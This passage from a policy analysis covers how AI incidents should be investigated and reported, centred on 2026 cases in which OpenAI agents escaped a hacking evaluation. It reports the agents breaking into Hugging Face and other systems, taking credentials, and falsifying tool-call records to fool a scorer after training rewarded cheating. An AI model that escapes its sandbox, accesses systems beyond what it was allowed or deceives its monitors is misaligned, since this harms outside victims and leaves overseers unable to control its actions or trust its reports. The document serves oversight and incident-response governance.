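On 28 July, the day before the investigators agreed terms with OpenAI, METR published the questions as part of a more ambitious proposal. According to The Decoder, developers would log incidents in which agents clearly act against the intentions of users or developers, and investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or at least review them thoroughly.

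| What METR asked for | What Wijk and colleagues had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct the incident | Nearly complete transcripts for 7–13 July, from the third visit |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Ability to search training data for similar incidents | None |
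| For the most thorough investigations, experiments that remove parts of the training data | None |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days |

METR also suggested narrower initial investigations to give the public basic facts quickly, and the work at OpenAI fits that description. A full investigation still has to be done, including into the questions about training whose answers would most help prevent a recurrence.

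### Who should investigate

There are four main ways to arrange an outside investigation.

| Arrangement | Who controls access | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary invitation | The developer, after the incident | It can start within days | The developer can limit the questions or invite nobody |
| Embedded evaluators | The developer, under terms it sets in advance | They already know the systems and may see the warning signs | They may grow close to the staff or have approved the test that went wrong |
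| Contracted auditors | The developer and auditor, by contract | The contract can fix access and publication rights before anything happens | The developer chooses and pays the auditor |
| Public investigator | The investigator, within limits set by law | It can demand records from an unwilling company | It needs new legislation and staff with rare expertise |

The two largest developers involved in the summer's incidents have promised the second arrangement. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting embedded third-party evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment.

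An evaluator already inside OpenAI might have heard about the message board in late May or seen the alert of 27 June. They could also have secured evidence before responders wiped the compromised machines. But this depends on whether embedded evaluators can see internal alerts and training runs, whom they can tell, and whether the company can remove them for raising an alarm. An evaluator who had approved the July tests would have been a poor choice to investigate them, so it would be sensible for embedded evaluators to preserve the evidence after a serious incident and for someone else to lead the inquiry.

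Auditors hired by a developer have a reason to please the company that pays them. A law could reduce this problem by having a public body assign the auditor, with the developer still paying. OpenAI has called for mandatory independent assessments, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. Such assessments would help after an incident only if the assessor could return and ask new questions.

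### The transport-safety model

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI want a federal body modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates aviation and other transport accidents in the United States. The NTSB can compel evidence, and aircraft operators must preserve wreckage and records. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* quotes their argument that no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the facts of the OpenAI incident. Their proposed body could demand documents and testimony and work with outside experts such as METR. It would need a clear trigger to open an investigation and would limit each investigation to the incident that triggered it. The law would protect some confidential information.

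Under its party system, the NTSB invites organisations whose staff, products or operations were involved in an accident to contribute technical expertise to the investigation. After an air crash, these might include the airline, the aircraft's manufacturer and the pilots' union. The Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates aviation, also takes part. The parties' specialists join working groups led by NTSB investigators and help to establish the facts. Lawyers and insurers can't represent a party. The parties can propose findings, but the NTSB does the final analysis and determines the probable cause.

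Critics object that this relies on the companies under investigation. A manufacturer's engineers may know the failed part better than anyone at the NTSB, so they can influence which tests the group runs and how it interprets the results. The manufacturer may also face lawsuits worth far more than the investigation costs. Its staff see the evidence early, while the victims' families and their lawyers cannot join the working groups.

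The system has some protection against this because the parties often have opposing interests. An airline that suspects a faulty engine has good reason to challenge the manufacturer's account. In the July incident, the same arrangement would put Hugging Face and the supplier of Artifactory in working groups with OpenAI, where they could question its account of how the agents got out and what they did next.

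They would be much less able to question OpenAI's account of training, because only OpenAI has those records and few outsiders know how its methods work. A party system for AI would be weakest here. A public investigator would need its own specialists, or independent ones under contract, who could run the models and search the training data themselves. Without them, it could still depend on the developer to explain the evidence, even with full legal powers.

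### What US law allowed by October 2026

US officials could already demand some records. CBS News reported in *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* that the state's attorney general had subpoenaed the company. Senator Hawley, who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, asked OpenAI for documents and for answers to 16 questions by 1 October. In *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, Toh (2026) wants Congress to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation.

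These powers are useful, but an attorney general mainly looks for violations of the law, and a Senate subcommittee covers many other subjects. Neither would normally have the people or computing power to analyse evidence on the scale of the July transcripts. They could hire experts, but would first need to know which records to request.

The larger gap is in what happens after a company reports an incident. In *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, LaRoche (2026) points out that state laws require developers to report safety incidents but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence they must keep. A subpoena is of little use if the company has already deleted the record under its normal policy. Members of Congress have proposed further measures, such as the AI Kill Switch Act, which would create a framework for independent oversight and a way to shut down dangerous models.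 In early September, it was still a bill.

### Judging whether an investigation was independent

An investigation can be independent in some respects and not in others. In the outside investigation at OpenAI, the choice of questions and dates probably limited the findings more than the free computing credit did, although payment tends to attract the most suspicion. The questions below apply to any outside investigation, and the answers are for the one at OpenAI.

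| Question | OpenAI, July–August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Could the company have refused the investigation or ended it early? | Yes. It invited the investigators and controlled their access |
| Who chose the questions and the period? | Both sides agreed the questions, one of which OpenAI requested. OpenAI set the dates |
| Who selected the evidence, and did the investigators test whether it was complete? | OpenAI selected it. The investigators tested it and found a large gap, which OpenAI then mostly filled |
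| Could they run the models and examine the training? | They could run Sol, but not the main model. Training was out of scope |
| Could they examine managers' decisions as well as the agents' behaviour? | No |
| Who paid, and do the investigators need the company's goodwill? | They took no fee but used free credit. METR depends on companies for future access |
| Who controlled the published text? | The investigators wrote it. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but not the general scope and terms |
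| Can anyone else check the findings? | Only in part, because the transcripts are not public |

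## Reporting incidents to regulators and sharing reports between companies

A full investigation takes weeks or months, but most laws on AI incidents give a company between one and fifteen days to make its first report, so companies will often have to report before they know the cause. The laws differ in how much a company must know about the cause before it has to report at all. In the Hugging Face case, this difference could determine whether OpenAI had to report anything.

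### Who has to report, and how fast

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, which are used in sensitive areas such as critical infrastructure, and for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable ones.

| Rule | Who reports, and to whom | What they must report | First deadline | Causal analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities | Serious incidents | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | Enough to show that a causal link is reasonably likely |
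| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, to the EU's AI Office | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | "Relevant information" and possible corrective measures |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that have signed it, to the AI Office | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | A chain of events and a root cause analysis |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Little more than the date and a brief summary |
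| New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers, to state authorities | Critical safety incidents, defined as in California | 72 hours in New York | Little more than the date and a brief summary |

According to the European Commission's *Article 73* page, a provider must report an incident immediately after establishing a causal link between its system and the incident, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link". It must report within 15 days of learning of the incident, even if its investigation is unfinished.

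The date when Article 73 takes effect is less clear. The Commission originally gave August 2026. The law firm Faegre Drinker reported that the first major amendment to the Act came into force in July. According to the National Law Review, the amendment delayed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Article 73 is in a different chapter from most of those duties, so its date may not have moved. But it covers only providers of high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical effect until the main rules for those systems apply.

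The guidance on Article 73 does not seem to be final either. The European Commission opened a consultation on a draft in September 2025 (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*). Latham & Watkins, another law firm, expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published one. According to A&O Shearman, the draft leaves out general-purpose models, so a final version with the same gap would not settle the Hugging Face case.

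Article 55 has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can follow the Code or show in another way that they comply. OpenAI has signed the whole Code. According to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, the Code's deadline for reporting cybersecurity breaches is five days, and the maximum fine for breaking the rules is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a company for supplying incomplete information.

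In the United States, California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's governor announced the 72-hour deadline when she signed that state's law in December 2025, and WXXI News reported in October that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. No federal law generally requires developers to report dangerous behaviour by a model, but CNA lists some narrower duties. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if they determine that it is material to investors. This duty didn't apply in July because OpenAI and Hugging Face were both private companies. All 50 states also require companies to notify people after certain breaches of personal information.

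The victim of an incident may also have to report it. Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* points out that the duty to report a data breach is the same whether or not a human was behind the attack. Hugging Face could therefore have met such a duty without knowing which model was responsible. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* argues that other decisions, such as what to tell an insurer, depend on who the attacker was.

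### What the Code of Practice asks for

Reports under the Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), must explain much more than reports under the American laws. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, a report must include the "chain of events", a "root cause analysis", the timeline, the harm, the affected parties, the model's involvement and any corrective action. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes a form, issued on 4 November 2025, for reporting the same information.

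A chain of events for the Commission would show what the agents did between 8 and 13 July and what made those actions possible, from the impossible tasks in May to the decision to restart the evaluations on 7 July, with the evidence for each link. A list of the agents' actions alone would be little more than a timeline.

The root cause analysis is harder to write. The agents did exploit an unknown flaw in Artifactory, but citing that flaw alone would not be enough, because agents had already found a new way out after OpenAI closed an earlier one. OpenAI's finding that training had rewarded cheating is a better candidate for the root cause, but the company would need to test it and list the other explanations it had considered. The analysis should also cover the company's own decisions, including how it handled early warnings. Otherwise the corrective measures are likely to cover only the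 model and its test environment.

The Code also refers to near misses, which the AI Act never mentions. According to Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, a developer must consider near misses when it identifies risks, and may have to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model because of them. These rules do not require the developer to report each near miss. It seems that the message board a team at OpenAI saw in late May should at least have prompted an internal reassessment.

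### Did OpenAI have to report the attack?

No court has decided whether OpenAI had to report the attack on Hugging Face. The answers here are an analysis of the wording and have no legal authority.

Even a serious incident may fall outside the EU AI Act's reporting rules if the model has not been released. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and Article 55 covers models already on the market. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, concludes that the attack probably falls outside the reporting rules because the model was unreleased and the evaluation was internal. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, takes the opposite view but warns that future incidents may not be reportable.

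The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this limit applies to a model that escapes from a closed test. According to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, a Commission official told Euronews that the Act could apply if the escape affected the EU market.

Küsters considers only the unreleased model, but some of the agents in the attack ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. If Sol was on the EU market at the time of the attack, Article 55 applied to it. OpenAI could reply that the attack would have happened without the Sol agents, or that those agents refused fewer requests than the version its customers use. The second reply seems stronger, but accepting it would let a developer avoid the duty to report by changing a model's settings before a test.

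Even if Article 55 applied, the incident had to be serious for reporting to be required. The table applies the EU and California definitions as Sidhu and colleagues quote them.

| Clause | Deciding words | Hugging Face incident | Reportable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU (a) | "death of a person, or serious harm to a person's health" | Neither company reported any | No |
| EU (b) | "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure | Hugging Face contained the intrusion, and it may not count as critical infrastructure | Probably not |
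| EU (c) | "infringement of obligations" that protect fundamental rights | Depends on whether the agents took personal data and whether a company had failed to protect it | Possibly |
| EU (d) | "serious harm to property or the environment" | The agents took data and credentials, but the cost is not public | Possibly |
| California (1), access to or theft of model weights | "results in death or bodily injury" | Nobody was hurt | No |
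| California (2), catastrophic risk | "Harm resulting from the materialisation" of such a risk | Far below the threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | No |
| California (3), loss of control | "causing death or bodily injury" | OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody was hurt | No |
| California (4), deception of the developer | "deceptive techniques" and "materially increased catastrophic risk" | Some agents falsified records | Arguably |

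The EU result depends mostly on the word "serious" in clause (d), which gives no figure. The Code's separate deadline for cybersecurity breaches suggests that a breach can qualify, but the Code doesn't specify how costly the breach has to be.

California's clause on loss of control does not cover the attack because it applies only to incidents "causing death or bodily injury". Only the fourth clause could cover the attack. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (July 2026), Arnold and Llerena doubted that it did. They divided the clause into three parts.

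- The model must use "deceptive techniques" against its developer "to subvert the controls or monitoring". Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had hidden anything. The falsified tool calls that Wijk and colleagues later found look like deception. But the agents meant to fool a scorer, and they got out of the test environment by exploiting a software flaw. A lawyer could argue that they deceived OpenAI and subverted its controls without using the deception to do so. This argument fails if the scorer counts as monitoring.
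- The deception must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour". ExploitGym tests hacking and was not designed to elicit deception, so this exception probably doesn't apply. It could apply if a developer were testing whether a model would fool its monitors and the model then attacked a real company.
- The deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest part to satisfy, since the damage was limited. On the other side, hundreds of agents coordinated an attack, and others later took over part of OpenAI's research systems. The clause doesn't say what the risk must have increased from.

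The reporting deadline may also have passed before anyone knew a report was due. If the falsified tool calls make the incident reportable, a 15-day period starting on 20 July would have ended on 4 August, but the outside investigators did not discover the falsification until mid-August. OpenAI may have known earlier. Arnold and Llerena argue that the law should not require a company to have this kind of information before it reports, because reporting is supposed to produce it. They would require reports of unexpected events, signs of advanced capabilities in areas such as hacking, and failures of safety or security. A rule based on unauthorised access to another company's systems would have been much easier to apply, because people can see the access in the logs before they understand the motive.

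OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face attack, according to Herbosch. It also filed a report about the German-language wiki, where its agents had exchanged messages. They made about 18,000 posts in two months, and OpenAI confirmed on 5 September that the agents were its own. Hennis doubts that the wiki incident met the Act's threshold. However, Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on a third case, the "RubyGems" incident.

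It is hard to tell which rule OpenAI was following, because the Commission has not said when it received the wiki report or which provision it was filed under. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU and what the companies have changed (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

### When several systems cause the harm

Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) object in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the draft guidance on Article 73 assumes an incident involves one system and one occurrence. In Germany's fuel market, by contrast, pricing algorithms began to react to one another, and prices rose although nobody had arranged the increase.

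Suppose 20 petrol stations use such algorithms. Removing any one algorithm might leave prices almost unchanged, so none would pass the but-for test. Each provider could truthfully say that its system had worked as designed and that prices would have risen anyway, and nobody would file a report.

The assumption that an incident is a single occurrence causes a similar problem. In the "Flash Crash" of 2010, automated trading systems reacted to one another and the total value of shares fell by nearly a trillion dollars within minutes. In an attack that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, the attackers split their work into tasks that each looked innocent to the model. Fernández Ashman and colleagues argue that the draft would not clearly make such an attack reportable, because the harm came from the tasks in combination.

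They want the guidance to state explicitly that unexpected behaviour can come from interactions between systems. They also want it to cover cumulative and non-physical harm from several occurrences, and to give outsiders and whistleblowers a confidential way to report.

The objection is probably stronger against the guidance than against the Act. The Act already covers incidents that a system leads to "indirectly", and Article 73 requires only a reasonable likelihood of a causal link. In the fuel example, the type of harm is a bigger obstacle, because higher petrol prices injure nobody and are not obviously "serious harm to property". Guidance can explain the Act's list of harms, but the EU would have to amend the Act to add to that list.

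Reports from outsiders seem the most useful of the three proposals. Researchers can compare prices across a market, which no single provider has much reason to do. Outside researchers also found the German wiki before any regulator did. Even inside companies, automatic monitoring misses many incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

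### Sharing reports voluntarily

Other companies often need different information from regulators, such as which settings to check. Several voluntary channels already exist or are in preparation.

| Channel | Who takes part | What they share | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) | Companies and researchers that join | Confidential reports of incidents and some near misses | Still a draft in August 2026, and OpenAI and Anthropic were outside the alliance behind it |
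| Frontier Model Forum | Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI | Vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities | Sharing began among members only |
| AI Incident Database | Anyone can submit a case | Public reports of harm or near harm | Rarely has the developer's own evidence |
| OECD common framework | Governments, companies and others that adopt it | A common set of fields for describing incidents | It makes reports easier to compare but does not oblige anyone to write one |

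The Open Secure AI Alliance proposed SAFE on 4 August 2026. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), the alliance has more than 120 members, including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike. Companies that joined SAFE would report an AI system that accessed somebody else's system without authorisation, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator suspected this was unauthorised. They would report these incidents regardless of what the agent intended or whether it believed it was in a simulation, and would preserve prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials.

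The draft sets four main deadlines:

- Members notify affected organisations as soon as possible. Cybersecurity Dive adds that customers should hear of a credible exposure of their data within 72 hours.
- They send SAFE a confidential report within four business days.
- They publish a preliminary factual report within 30 days, where appropriate.
- They report on their fixes within 90 days.

OpenAI met or exceeded the first two standards without belonging to SAFE. It told Hugging Face about the credentials on 20 July and published its first account the next day. The draft might have made more difference in May, when OpenAI's agents created the repository on Hugging Face. This would have been reportable as unauthorised access, although it did no known harm. A report could have prompted Hugging Face to look for exposed credentials six weeks before the attack. But OpenAI would first have had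 to notice what its agents had done and recognise that it was important, which is doubtful given how it handled other warnings that month.

The Frontier Model Forum includes the two large developers missing from the alliance. Its members signed an agreement in March 2025 to share safety information, which recipients may use only for purposes such as testing models, improving safeguards and preparing for incidents. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) says the agreement has already led to concrete improvements at member firms, but gives no details. The arrangement would be more useful for incidents like July's if it also included companies such as Hugging Face and Irregular.

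A developer may have to describe the same incident to the AI Office, a US state and a voluntary exchange. If all three used common fields from the OECD's framework, the developer would have less work and the reports would be easier to match. The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 is meant to align with the framework, according to A&O Shearman. However, two authorities can use the same form and still disagree about whether an event should be reported.

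Organisations also disagree about which events companies should have to report. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* recommends a system that includes mandatory reports to an independent body. The Forum accepts mandatory reports for clearly defined incidents but thinks voluntary channels suit near misses better, because too many reports would hide the important ones. The Forum's members are the companies that would have to file those reports, so they have an interest in keeping the requirement narrow. Its concern about volume is still reasonable, since a large developer presumably sees many alerts. A compromise would be to require individual reports only when an agent has reached an outside system, and periodic summaries of all other events.

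Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, list seven features of a reporting system, starting with its policy goal. A system meant to punish negligence needs names and proof, while one meant to spread lessons can often omit names but needs technical detail that companies are reluctant to give.

### Why companies withhold reports

A company that reports an incident bears most of the burden, while other companies get much of the benefit. The Forum mentions fear of regulatory penalties, legal liability and competitive disadvantage, as well as uncertainty about what companies can legally share. Arnold and Llerena add that companies that volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those that stay silent.

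Regulators may be able to encourage reporting by reducing its cost as well as by raising fines. To use invented figures, suppose that reporting an incident would cost a company €2 million in legal fees and lost business, and that concealing it would bring a €15 million fine if the Commission found out. A company that considers only money will report when the chance of discovery is above 2/15, or about 13%. If legal protection halves the cost of reporting, the threshold falls to about 7%.

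In *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, Buie-Moltz reports two views on this from the University of Virginia's business school. Timothy Laseter worries that companies will hide problems if a report automatically leads to punishment. Chris Parker compares AI incidents with product recalls, where companies need reasons to disclose a defect and must face credible consequences if they don't. The two views are compatible if the law punishes concealment more heavily than the incident itself. The Code goes some way towards this by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

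The usual model for protecting people who report is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) cites it as an example of what SAFE is trying to do. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others report safety problems to NASA, which is not their regulator, and NASA removes their names before it shares anything. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) generally can't use these reports to punish anyone, unless they concern accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation another way, it normally waives the penalty, provided the violation was inadvertent and the person reported it to NASA within ten days.

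Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice-president, told Axios that SAFE follows NASA's system, and compared the software around an agent to a flight recorder. But NASA's system relies on written accounts, while accident investigators examine flight recorders. SAFE would combine both kinds of evidence, so its reports would contain far more sensitive material than a pilot's account, and companies might reasonably want stronger protection.

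Confidentiality should be fairly easy to copy, although SAFE would invite government agencies as observers, which may make some companies cautious. Anonymity is much harder to copy because only a few companies train frontier models, whereas many thousands of pilots fly similar aircraft. A report about an unreleased model that found unknown software flaws would identify the model's developer to most people in the industry. Removing those details would protect the company, but others might need them to judge whether they share the cause.

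Limited immunity is the most promising of the three remedies, but SAFE can't offer it, because an industry group has no power to waive a regulator's penalty. The draft has no formal safe harbour. A law could grant immunity for near misses but not for accidents, as the FAA does. Under such a law, OpenAI could have reported the events of late May without risking a penalty for them, but it would have had no immunity for the attack in July. Companies would therefore have a reason to report early. The law would also have to exclude deliberate misconduct and let regulators act on evidence from other sources. Otherwise, a company could use a report to protect itself from a case it already expected.

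Another difference is that NASA takes reports from individuals rather than airlines. A similar system for AI would let a member of the team that saw the message board in May report it to a neutral body, even if nobody senior at OpenAI had understood the problem.

### Facts first, causes later

Companies can report quickly without guessing at causes if they report in stages. The Frontier Model Forum warns that setting deadlines as if companies had already finished their root cause analysis will produce unreliable reports. Arnold and Llerena suggest that a company should send a simple notice and explain later if a full report would interfere with stopping the harm. The Code already works roughly like this. After the first report, a signatory sends updates every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

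The table applies the Code's timetable to July, using its five-day deadline and counting from 20 July.

| Stage | Due | What it should contain | Hugging Face example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to those affected | Immediately | What they need to protect themselves | The credentials that the agents held |
| First report | 25 July | Known events, systems and affected parties, with causes marked as hypotheses | Two models got out of a hacking test; their motive is uncertain |
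| Updates | About 22 August, then every four weeks | New evidence and dated corrections | Agents also entered accounts on other services; some transcripts contain false entries |
| Final report | Within 60 days of resolution | Tested causes, fixes and remaining doubts | Whether training made the attack more likely, and why early warnings went no further |

Corrections were needed in July. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* describes how OpenAI later disclosed the agents' access to accounts on four other services. The explanation of the agents' motive also changed, from stealing solutions to understanding the scorer.

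When a company corrects a statement, it should date the correction, leave the original visible and explain what evidence led to the change. Suppose another developer had responded to the July account by hiding the answers to its tests. It would learn from a dated correction in August that this fix might not be enough. If OpenAI had replaced the old text without notice, the developer might never have noticed the change. Dates also help regulators judge whether a company reported an important fact promptly or held it back.

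When reports are filed in stages, a company could submit an almost empty first report and keep promising more. Regulators can limit this by requiring the first report to include some facts that don't depend on a theory of the cause, such as when the company learned of the incident, whom it has told, which systems were involved and what evidence it has preserved.

It is also unclear when an incident counts as resolved. If this one counted as resolved on 20 July, when OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and began removing their access, the final report would have been due by 18 September. If an incident is resolved only once the company has corrected the causes in training, the deadline could be many months later. It would be better to set a fixed date for the first causal analysis and let the company revise the analysis later.

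### Bills in Congress

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act. Buie-Moltz reports that it would require developers of advanced AI to manage risks, undergo independent audits and report incidents. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act the same day. It would require a way to shut down certain powerful systems and would give federal officials emergency powers to intervene.

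Neither bill was law by mid-September, when CNA found no general federal duty to report dangerous behaviour. Any bill that does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centres, according to a Financial Times article that Uuk summarises. The new majorities may revive these bills or write their own.

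CNA also describes a bill that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Unless the final wording limits reporting to cases that involve injury or increased catastrophic risk, the bill would probably cover the attack on Hugging Face much more clearly than California's law does. Congress would still have to decide how companies should distinguish an attempt to evade oversight from an agent's clumsy attempt to finish its task, preferably in a way that doesn't require them to determine the agent's motive first.

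## Reporting to national-security agencies and warning other countries

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government website, and Australia learned of it 84 days later. Australia and the United States are allies, so there was little risk that anyone would treat the breach as an attack. A similar breach of a Chinese ministry could have been much more dangerous, which is one reason security agencies want to hear about such incidents early.

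### Why security agencies receive reports

A report on an AI incident often describes how the agent broke into a system. Until the supplier fixes the flaw, anyone who obtains the report can use it to break in the same way. Security agencies are used to handling such information, and they can warn the organisations at risk without making the flaw public.

A foreign victim may also mistake an accident for an attack. Hugging Face at first thought an attacker was behind OpenAI's agents, which had reached it through other people's systems. A foreign ministry with the same evidence would probably suspect an intelligence service. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Christopher LaRoche, who says it is unclear how Washington or Beijing would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A developer can explain what its agent did, but only the government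 can say whether its own hackers were in the same network.

The drawback of reporting to agencies such as the National Security Agency (NSA) is that they break into foreign systems as well as protecting domestic ones. The United States and the UK each have a formal process for deciding whether to tell a supplier about a newly found flaw or keep it for intelligence use. A developer that reports a flaw to such an agency should therefore also tell the supplier directly.

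### What the US agencies ask for

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) is the voluntary guidance of 16 October that defines a control incident. According to ExecutiveGov, the title uses "super intelligence" because a recent executive order directs US agencies to use that term for AI in official communications. The term therefore does not indicate how capable a system is.

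The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Three of its ten practices concern reporting. The table is based on the summary in the National Law Review.

| What the developer shares | With whom | Is it required? |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that an agent compromised or exploited a system | The affected organisations, including any the agent only passed through | Only if another law requires it |
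| A cybersecurity incident | The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and law enforcement | Only if another law requires it |
| Control incidents and near misses, with an explanation of the agent's actions | AI centres at NIST, the US standards agency, and at the NSA | No |
| Lessons from the incident | Other developers, evaluators and suppliers, and the public where appropriate | Only if another law requires it |

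Developers should meet their legal duties first and then send the voluntary reports, which should focus on what the agent did without permission and why. Such reports would be more useful for finding causes than an ordinary report of a break-in, and they would also cover incidents that don't involve one. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026), Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August. An office that collected only hacking reports might never have heard about them.

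The definition leaves out agents that an attacker has hijacked, because it treats them as following instructions. A developer might report such a case to CISA as a cyberattack, but the two AI centres would presumably want to know too. An executive at the security firm Mitiga makes a broader complaint in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He says that none of the victims he lists was training or evaluating an agent when it was affected, so none belongs to the guidance's main audience. His firm sells incident response, so it has an interest in this argument, but victims do need to know which logs to save and which credentials to revoke.

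A law passed in 2022 would require critical infrastructure organisations to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours. According to MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026), the rule to implement it was still under White House review on 11 November. The rule might eventually require a hospital to report an attack by an AI agent without requiring anything of the agent's developer. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* mentions a Senate bill that would cover some developers by requiring large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours.

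President Trump has also set up a "Super Intelligence Force", chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*), which gives it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards).

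The task force's leaders have warned companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification", but their first meeting did not cover new laws or rules. Clayton has said mandatory reporting is under consideration. In a commentary for Delo, a Slovenian newspaper, Lizzi C. Lee and Simon Hedlin point out that the task force is not a regulator. So far it has mainly added political pressure. Unless its reporting system replaces some of the existing ones, a developer may have to describe the same incident to four federal offices while still trying to stop the agent.

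### The UK's arrangement

The UK keeps AI testing further from its intelligence agencies. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) belongs to the science ministry. The National Cyber Security Centre, which helps organisations deal with cyberattacks, is part of GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart. The two bodies work together. AISI depends on voluntary agreements with developers, and no UK law specifically requires developers to report control incidents.

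Neither the UK nor the US can therefore rely on receiving a report, but the UK may be better able to analyse one. Lee and Hedlin put AISI's budget at nearly $90 million a year, compared with $15 million for NIST's AI centre. Rerunning an incident takes expert staff and a lot of computing power, so the difference in budget probably matters more than which ministry is in charge.

AISI has also shown that a government body with close ties to security agencies can publish causal evidence. In its report on the unsanctioned actions in its own tests, AISI gave the number of runs, described the worst case and admitted to a faulty prompt. This was easier than it would be for a developer's incident, because AISI had run the tests and needed less evidence from others.

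### What secrecy costs

When an agency classifies a finding, only people with a security clearance can read it, and most staff at AI developers have none. Suppose an agency learns that one company's training rewarded its agents for breaking out of tests, and classifies the finding. A cleared employee at a second company could read it but could not tell uncleared colleagues why they should check their own training.

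The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a government body, from information sharing, in which developers, researchers and governments continually exchange what they know to prevent harm. A company can report incidents perfectly without contributing anything to information sharing.

Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to correct. If a security agency had classified OpenAI's first explanation of the Hugging Face attack, outside investigators might never have had the chance to correct it.

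A similar argument concerns how the US government tests models. According to Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, the White House does not plan to publish its framework for judging the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. Critics point out that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods. The article replies that the science is too immature for a real safety certificate, and that the government gets advance knowledge of new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. This is a reasonable argument for withholding a list of attacks a new model can carry out, but a poor one for withholding the finding that agents with impossible tasks tend to look for a way out, which would not help attackers.

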